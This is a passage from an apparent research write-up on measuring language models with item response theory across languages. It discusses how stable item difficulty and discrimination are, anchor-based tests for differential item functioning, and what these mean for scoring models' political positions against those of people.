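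Difficulty was fairly stable across languages. In the simplest model, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.50 for the maths problems and 0.52 for the knowledge questions. For the maths problems, it ranged from 0.19 for French and Telugu to 0.72 for German and Russian. Discrimination hardly carried over, with an average correlation of about 0.10 on both tests. When the researchers split the language models into two halves within one language, the estimates agreed well, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference.

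To look for DIF, they used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors and compared the rest with English. On average, 48% of the remaining maths problems and 32% of the remaining knowledge questions had shifted significantly. If none of the anchors had DIF, the shares among all items would be about 36% and 24%, which is still a lot for direct translations.

Political statements may be harder to translate than these questions, because the difficulties of science and medical questions were more stable than those of questions on business, humanities and social science. If discriminations for political items are equally unstable, weights estimated in English shouldn't be used to score answers in French. A quarter of the Political Compass Test's 18 economic items would also provide only four or five anchors.

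Anchors can't reveal a shift that affects every item equally. If a model answers every statement further left in French, the method records a change in the model's position, but the answers would fit equally well if the model's position were the same in both languages and every item had shifted. This ambiguity matters when interpreting the large shifts in total scores between languages, and studies such as *Clash of Languages* (2026), which found that the prompting language was the dominant systematic influence on models' political neutrality.

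Comparing models with people is hard because nobody has established which political items work the same way for both. A joint analysis in effect treats every item as an anchor, meaning an item assumed to work the same way in both groups. Researchers could instead use only items that don't depend on having a job, a tax bill or an electorate as anchors, then repeat the analysis with a different set. If a model is to the left of the average Democrat with one set of anchors and to the right with another, the data don't determine which side it is on.
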